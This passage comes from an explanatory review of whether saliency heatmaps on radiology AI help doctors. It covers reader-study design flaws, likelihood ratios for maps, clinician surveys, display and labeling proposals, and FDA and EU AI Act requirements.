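Residents improved most on the large pneumothoraces, which the software almost always detected, so a second look is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the study can't separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of an alert, because doctors could tell from any color on the image that the software had found something. A score-only condition could have displayed "abnormality suspected, right side" without marking the exact location.

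The specialists' specificity rose from 90.9% to 95.6%. The map's content probably mattered even less for this gain, because the software usually showed no heatmap on a side without a pneumothorax. The absence of a heatmap may have reassured specialists who were unsure, but the same reassurance would be dangerous if the software had missed a small pneumothorax.

The lung CT study has a more impressive result but a weaker design. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists assess 912 images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. The paper attributes both improvements to Grad-CAM.

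The radiologists were seeing the same images for the second time, which could have made them faster and more accurate even without a map. The paper describes no washout period, and no group repeated the task without Grad-CAM or saw only the model's prediction. The model's reported test accuracy was as high as 99.9%, so radiologists who could infer its prediction from the map and copied it would have been about as accurate as the model.

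The number of images also makes the study look larger than it is. The model's test set of 912 images came from 24 patients, with 38 images each. If the radiologists used that set, their accuracy of 96.7% means about 30 wrong answers each. A radiologist could have made all of those errors on a single patient, and recognizing that patient the second time could account for nearly all of the improvement.

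### What a prospective trial adds

A reader study with stored films can show that a map changes decisions, but it cannot show what happens to patients. Nakamura and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they did not measure changes in treatment. A prospective trial follows new patients, so it can count the CT scans doctors order, the chest drains they insert and the diagnoses they delay. It also includes the interruptions and time pressure of a normal shift, and it can run long enough for doctors to stop noticing the maps.

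The simplest study would show every radiologist the model's score and randomize, for each patient, whether the software also displays the map. This is much stronger than comparing results before and after a hospital installs a product, since staff, patients and equipment may change in the meantime. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* is a before-and-after study of a tool that groups the pixels highlighted by integrated gradients and draws circles around them. The circles were introduced together with the AI's predictions, so the comparison can't show what the circles added.

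A prospective trial needs many patients because it can't add extra AI errors. Suppose the model flags 5% of films and half of its flags are wrong. Each group would then need 22,000 films to include 550 false flags. A large hospital might manage this within a year or so, but a trial of missed small pneumothoraces could take far longer.

It is also harder in a trial to establish whether a flag was correct. If a radiologist accepts a false flag and orders a CT scan, the scan will reveal the error. If she rejects a flag, the patient may never have a scan, and nobody will know whether she was right. The trial could scan a random sample of these patients or follow them for a year, but both options cost money, and a scan exposes patients to radiation. A reader study with known diagnoses is therefore still the better way to measure how often radiologists are right to reject a flag.

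Reporting guidelines make such trials easier to judge. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for randomized trials, recommends that researchers report which version of the AI they used, what it displayed, how its output contributed to decisions, and any analysis of its errors. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers early clinical studies and recommends reporting how people used the system in practice.

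A trial can follow these guidelines and still lack a score-only group. Researchers testing a saliency map should also report its method and color scale, when the software hides it, and the results for right and wrong AI predictions separately. If they also publish the answers for each film, a hospital can check whether the map reduced errors on many films or only on a few unusual ones.

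## What a radiologist should expect from a map

A radiologist who sees a red patch over the right upper lung may think there is probably a nodule underneath. Her expectation is *calibrated* if her confidence matches how often she would be right for this finding, model and hospital. If such patches make her 80% sure of a nodule, about 80% of them should have one underneath.

The true figure can be much lower. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, 52.9% of DenseNet-121's flags at Stanford were correct. When a flag was correct, the map's strongest point fell inside the experts' outline 68.7% of the time. Multiplying the two gives about 36%, so a radiologist there should expect to find the flagged disease under the strongest point for just over one flag in three. This is approximate because the experts didn't outline pneumonia.

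### How far a good map should change her mind

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a sign should change a belief. Here the sign is a good-looking map, and the question is whether the flag is correct:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{share of correct flags with a good map}}{\text{share of wrong flags with a good map}}$$

The radiologist converts her probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, and multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves her probability unchanged, and doctors usually regard a ratio of 10 as strong evidence.

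In Hanoi, 504 of DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags were correct. If a "good" map is one in the half most concentrated on the chest, about 288 of the correct flags and 292 of the wrong ones had good maps. That is 57% of the correct flags and 45% of the wrong ones, so the ratio is about 1.3. The table compares this with the result for the model's confidence and with the training hospital.

| Flags | Share correct | Likelihood ratio |
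|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, all | 43.4% | |
| Hanoi, more concentrated half | 49.7% | 1.3 |
| Hanoi, less concentrated half | 37.1% | 0.8 |
| Hanoi, more confident half | 57.9% | 1.8 |
| Hanoi, less confident half | 28.9% | 0.5 |
| NIH, all | 36.4% | |
| NIH, more concentrated half | 35.2% | 0.95 |

Suppose the radiologist has looked at the film and thinks there is a 30% chance of a nodule. A good map with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 should raise her estimate to 36%. A map with the ratio from the NIH should lower it to 29%. She would need a ratio of about 9 to go from 30% to 80%.

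Even a likelihood ratio of 1.3 is probably too high for a radiologist who knows which finding the model has flagged, because it partly reflects the mix of findings in Hanoi. When each finding was analyzed separately, the median AUROC for using the maps to tell correct flags from wrong ones was only 0.53. If the values for correct and wrong flags follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

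A disappointing map should also change her mind only a little. The less concentrated half of the maps had a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, which would lower her estimate from 30% to 25%. A map that highlights the shoulder may be a much stronger warning that a nodule flag is wrong, but such maps were rare.

These ratios are for a computed measure. A radiologist judging maps by eye might get a higher ratio, or a lower one if neat patches mislead her.

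One experiment offers some evidence that saliency heatmaps reduce automation bias, or over-reliance on AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that inexperienced radiologists showed this bias in 41.7% of manipulated cases with ordinary AI output and in 20.0% with heatmaps. The heatmaps came in a later phase, so practice may explain part of the drop. Errors created by researchers may also produce odder maps than a model's own errors. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced readers showed the bias in about one in six manipulated cases.

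### What clinicians want from an explanation

Many radiologists want maps. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents in one metropolitan area. Among the residents, 65% considered heatmaps of the model's attention necessary for an explainable model, as did 79% of the senior radiologists, who had more than ten years' experience. Larger shares of both groups (70% and 86%) wanted the model to base its predictions on relevant image features.

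The groups differed most on standardized scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast imaging. These were important to 86% of the senior radiologists and none of the residents. The senior group's percentages are rough because it had only about 14 people. Still, a category with an agreed meaning is easier to act on than a colored patch on a saliency map.

Of the 46 participants, 42 considered explainability necessary for trust, but most said that a model without explainability could enter their workflow if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. When evaluating a model's output, they consider performance first, then confidence, then explanation. That order fits the results from Hanoi, where confidence was a better guide than the map.

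Their plans for handling disagreement are more worrying. If the model contradicted their diagnosis, 16 residents and 10 senior radiologists would examine its explanation. This is sensible if the explanation helps separate right from wrong predictions, but a map with a ratio near 1 can't settle a disagreement. A radiologist who uses it as a tiebreaker will mostly be judging how neat the patch looks.

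The senior radiologists were more cautious about using explanations to detect bias. Although 86% worried about biased data or training, only half thought an explainable model would reveal such bias better, and the other half were unsure. That uncertainty is reasonable, since maps failed to expose unsuspected shortcuts.

Clinicians' ratings don't show whether maps help them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 33 studies that measured whether clinicians understood the explanations, and 25 reported a benefit. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made decisions safer. Two found a benefit, two found harm, and the other two had mixed or null results.

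In one study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six types of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood it. In another, 45 emergency physicians used an accurate model with Grad-CAM maps during real shifts, and it didn't change their diagnoses. Ten radiologists who tried maps for prostate lesions rated them poorly, mainly because the maps put the lesions in the wrong place.

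### Mistaking a map for an outline or a measure of certainty

A patch with a smooth edge on a saliency map looks like the outline of a lesion, so a reader may assume that its border marks where the disease ends. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, a trade report, notes that clinicians may take the map to mark the finding itself, when it actually marks what influenced the model.

Researchers can blur this distinction too. Ketabi and colleagues suggest that developers could use a model's attention map to segment, or outline, a structure or lesion. *PulmoX-Net* gives better advice by recommending that Grad-CAM be treated as coarse localization, not segmentation. As Qiu's measurements showed, few boxes drawn from such maps match a radiologist's box closely enough to be used for measurement.

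A reader may also take strong colors to mean that the model is certain. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, a common reason for wanting explainable models was to express a degree of certainty in the radiology report. An ordinary saliency map can't show how certain the model is once the software has rescaled the map's colors.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons about displays that could accompany an AI's outlines of anatomy during pituitary surgery. The displays were mock-ups on a single image and included a saliency map, a map of the model's certainty, and a percentage for its certainty about each structure.

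The surgeons rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each display showed how accurate the prediction was. The saliency map got the lowest average, 3.53, compared with 4.38 for the percentage. That is still above the midpoint, so the surgeons tended to agree that the map showed accuracy, which it doesn't. One surgeon recognized this and said of the map, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

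The colors may have added to the confusion. Dark blue meant high certainty on one map and high importance on the other, so the surgeons had to rely on the written explanation to know which meaning applied. A hospital whose software offers both kinds of map should use different colors for each.

Surgeons preferred the certainty displays, but these aren't easy to interpret either. One asked whether 75% certainty was enough to drill next to the carotid artery. Another expected to accept 80% if the other structures were in the 60s but reject it if they were in the 90s. A percentage helps only if the reader knows how often predictions with that percentage are right.

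### Better labels and displays

A vendor could start by stating the hit rate for each finding, because an average hides the differences between them. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, Chapagai and colleagues measured a hit rate of 0.327 over all findings but 0.053 for pleural thickening. A radiologist who knew only the average would expect the map to mark about one in three cases of pleural thickening, but it marked only about one in twenty.

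The hit rate should also describe the maps that readers see. If software shows a map only when the model flags something, the label should give the hit rate for flagged findings. For the vision transformer at Stanford, this was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for all annotated findings. A label with the higher figure would mislead readers about the product, even though the figure is accurate for the test. The label should also state the share of flags that are wrong, since no map can mark a finding that isn't there.

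Readers may not use a number just because it is printed. In the 2024 dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians could see the model's confidence but trusted its uncertain predictions as much as its confident ones. Readers may also compare hit rates in the way the surgeon described. A rate of 0.5 for one finding can look good beside 0.05 for another, although it means the map's strongest point misses the finding half the time.

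For findings where the map does no better than a fixed guess, the vendor could omit the map. In the annotated NIH images, the strongest point on the vision transformer's maps never fell on an infiltration or a pneumothorax, so showing its maps for those findings would be hard to justify. The software should then display a notice that no map is available for the finding. Otherwise, a radiologist might take the lack of color to mean that the lung is normal.

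Leaving information out can improve decisions. In a breast cancer study in the 51-study review, 28 clinicians saw displays of increasing detail, from the AI's output alone to maps of the tumor with confidence scores. They diagnosed less accurately with the more detailed displays than with the simplest one, and found the detailed displays harder to understand. Extra detail won't always do harm, but given this result, anyone who wants to add a map should have to show that it helps.

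When the software does show a map, it could display the real grid. If a nodule map has 10 by 10 cells, coloring whole squares would make it obvious that the model hasn't traced a lesion one centimeter wide. One remaining problem is that each cell also depends on tissue outside it. Djoumessi and colleagues addressed this in their retinal display by making each box as large as the area its evidence came from. They also told the ophthalmologists that some boxes might contain healthy tissue. Every reader who saw boxes got this warning, so the study can't show whether it helped.

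A fixed color scale would reduce the confusion about certainty, because weak evidence would look pale. The key could be labeled "contribution to the nodule score" instead of "attention", with the model's confidence printed separately. Confidence is worth showing because keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false flags by 6 to 14 percentage points at every hospital Chapagai and colleagues tested.

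Making maps look better is a less promising remedy. Ketabi and colleagues recommend adjusting models so that their maps overlap more with experts' outlines. This could help a reader find a lesion on a film, but the likelihood ratio depends on how maps for correct flags differ from maps for wrong ones. If the adjustment makes both kinds of map look more convincing, a radiologist will trust the flags more without getting better at telling which ones are correct.

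### Reading first, and practicing on errors

To use a likelihood ratio, a radiologist needs a starting probability, and she can form her own only if she reads the film before seeing the map. Khan and colleagues suggest that users make an initial decision before switching on the overlay, to reduce the influence of the AI's answer. In radiology, the software could hide the map until she has recorded whether she sees a nodule and how sure she is.

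Reading the image before seeing the map protects the radiologist's first impression, but not necessarily her final decision, since the student radiographers changed their minds. It also removes the map's main advantage for a hidden nodule, a shorter search. A department might therefore require an unaided reading for flags that could lead to a biopsy, but not for a routine second look.

Training could show radiologists what maps look like when the model is wrong. If a course shows only correct predictions with neat patches, they learn to take a neat patch as a sign that the model is right. A better set of cases would include false flags with neat maps and true nodules with poor ones, in the proportions that occur at the hospital. For each case, the radiologist would estimate the chance that the flag is right and then see the answer. If she says 80% for 40 flags and only 20 are right, she learns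 that she trusts these maps too much.

Warning people is easier than training them, but a warning may not be enough. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, people who saw saliency maps didn't give lower ratings when warned about shortcuts. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and concluded that the benefits of working with AI depend partly on training and well-calibrated trust. They also found that some explanations led to over-reliance because users inferred too much certainty from them. These findings support teaching people to read a display, but they don't show that practice on wrong maps works.

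The course should measure correct flags as well as false ones, to check that a radiologist's estimates become more accurate and not just lower. After seeing twenty misleading maps in a row, she may start dismissing every flag.

Some displays are designed to make the reader compare alternatives instead of looking at one patch. The 51-study review describes two small studies of such displays that reported safer decisions. One gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Neither study tested an ordinary saliency map. Showing similar cases isn't a reliable remedy, since example images did not clearly protect physicians from wrong advice in the experiment with boxes.

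### Rechecking at the hospital

Since the likelihood ratio differed between the NIH and Hanoi, a hospital should measure its own, and it can use radiologists' judgments instead of a computed score. Suppose it collects 100 correct and 100 wrong nodule flags, with CT scans showing which are which. The radiologists look at each film and map and record whether the map makes the flag more convincing. If they say yes for 70 of the correct flags and 50 of the wrong ones, the ratio is 1.4, with a confidence interval from about 1.1 to 1.8.

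This ratio would still reflect both the map and what the radiologists see on the film. To separate the two, each radiologist could estimate the chance of a nodule before and after seeing the map, and the hospital would then check which estimates were more accurate. If 75% of the flags a radiologist rates at 80% before seeing the map are nodules, but only 55% of those she rates at 80% afterwards are, the map has made her overconfident.

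The hospital should repeat the check when the vendor changes the model, and it needs separate results for each finding it wants to use maps for. That requires many labeled cases. A hospital with only a few would probably do better to use them to adjust the model's thresholds.

### What the rules require

U.S. labeling rules already apply to software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images. The labeling must describe the intended users and their recommended training, how they should read images with the software, and the situations in which it may fail. It must also summarize the performance tests. Hit rates for each finding would fit in that summary, but the rules don't require a saliency map. Strong and colleagues note that the FDA's guiding principles on transparency also emphasize how well the human and the AI perform together, as distinct from how well the AI performs alone.

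The European Union's AI Act treats most AI-based radiology software as high-risk. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits and help users interpret its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of the risk of over-reliance, and overriding it when necessary. A saliency map may help users interpret the output, but neither article requires one, and displaying a map wouldn't by itself satisfy either article.

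These duties don't apply yet. An amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which should include most radiology software.
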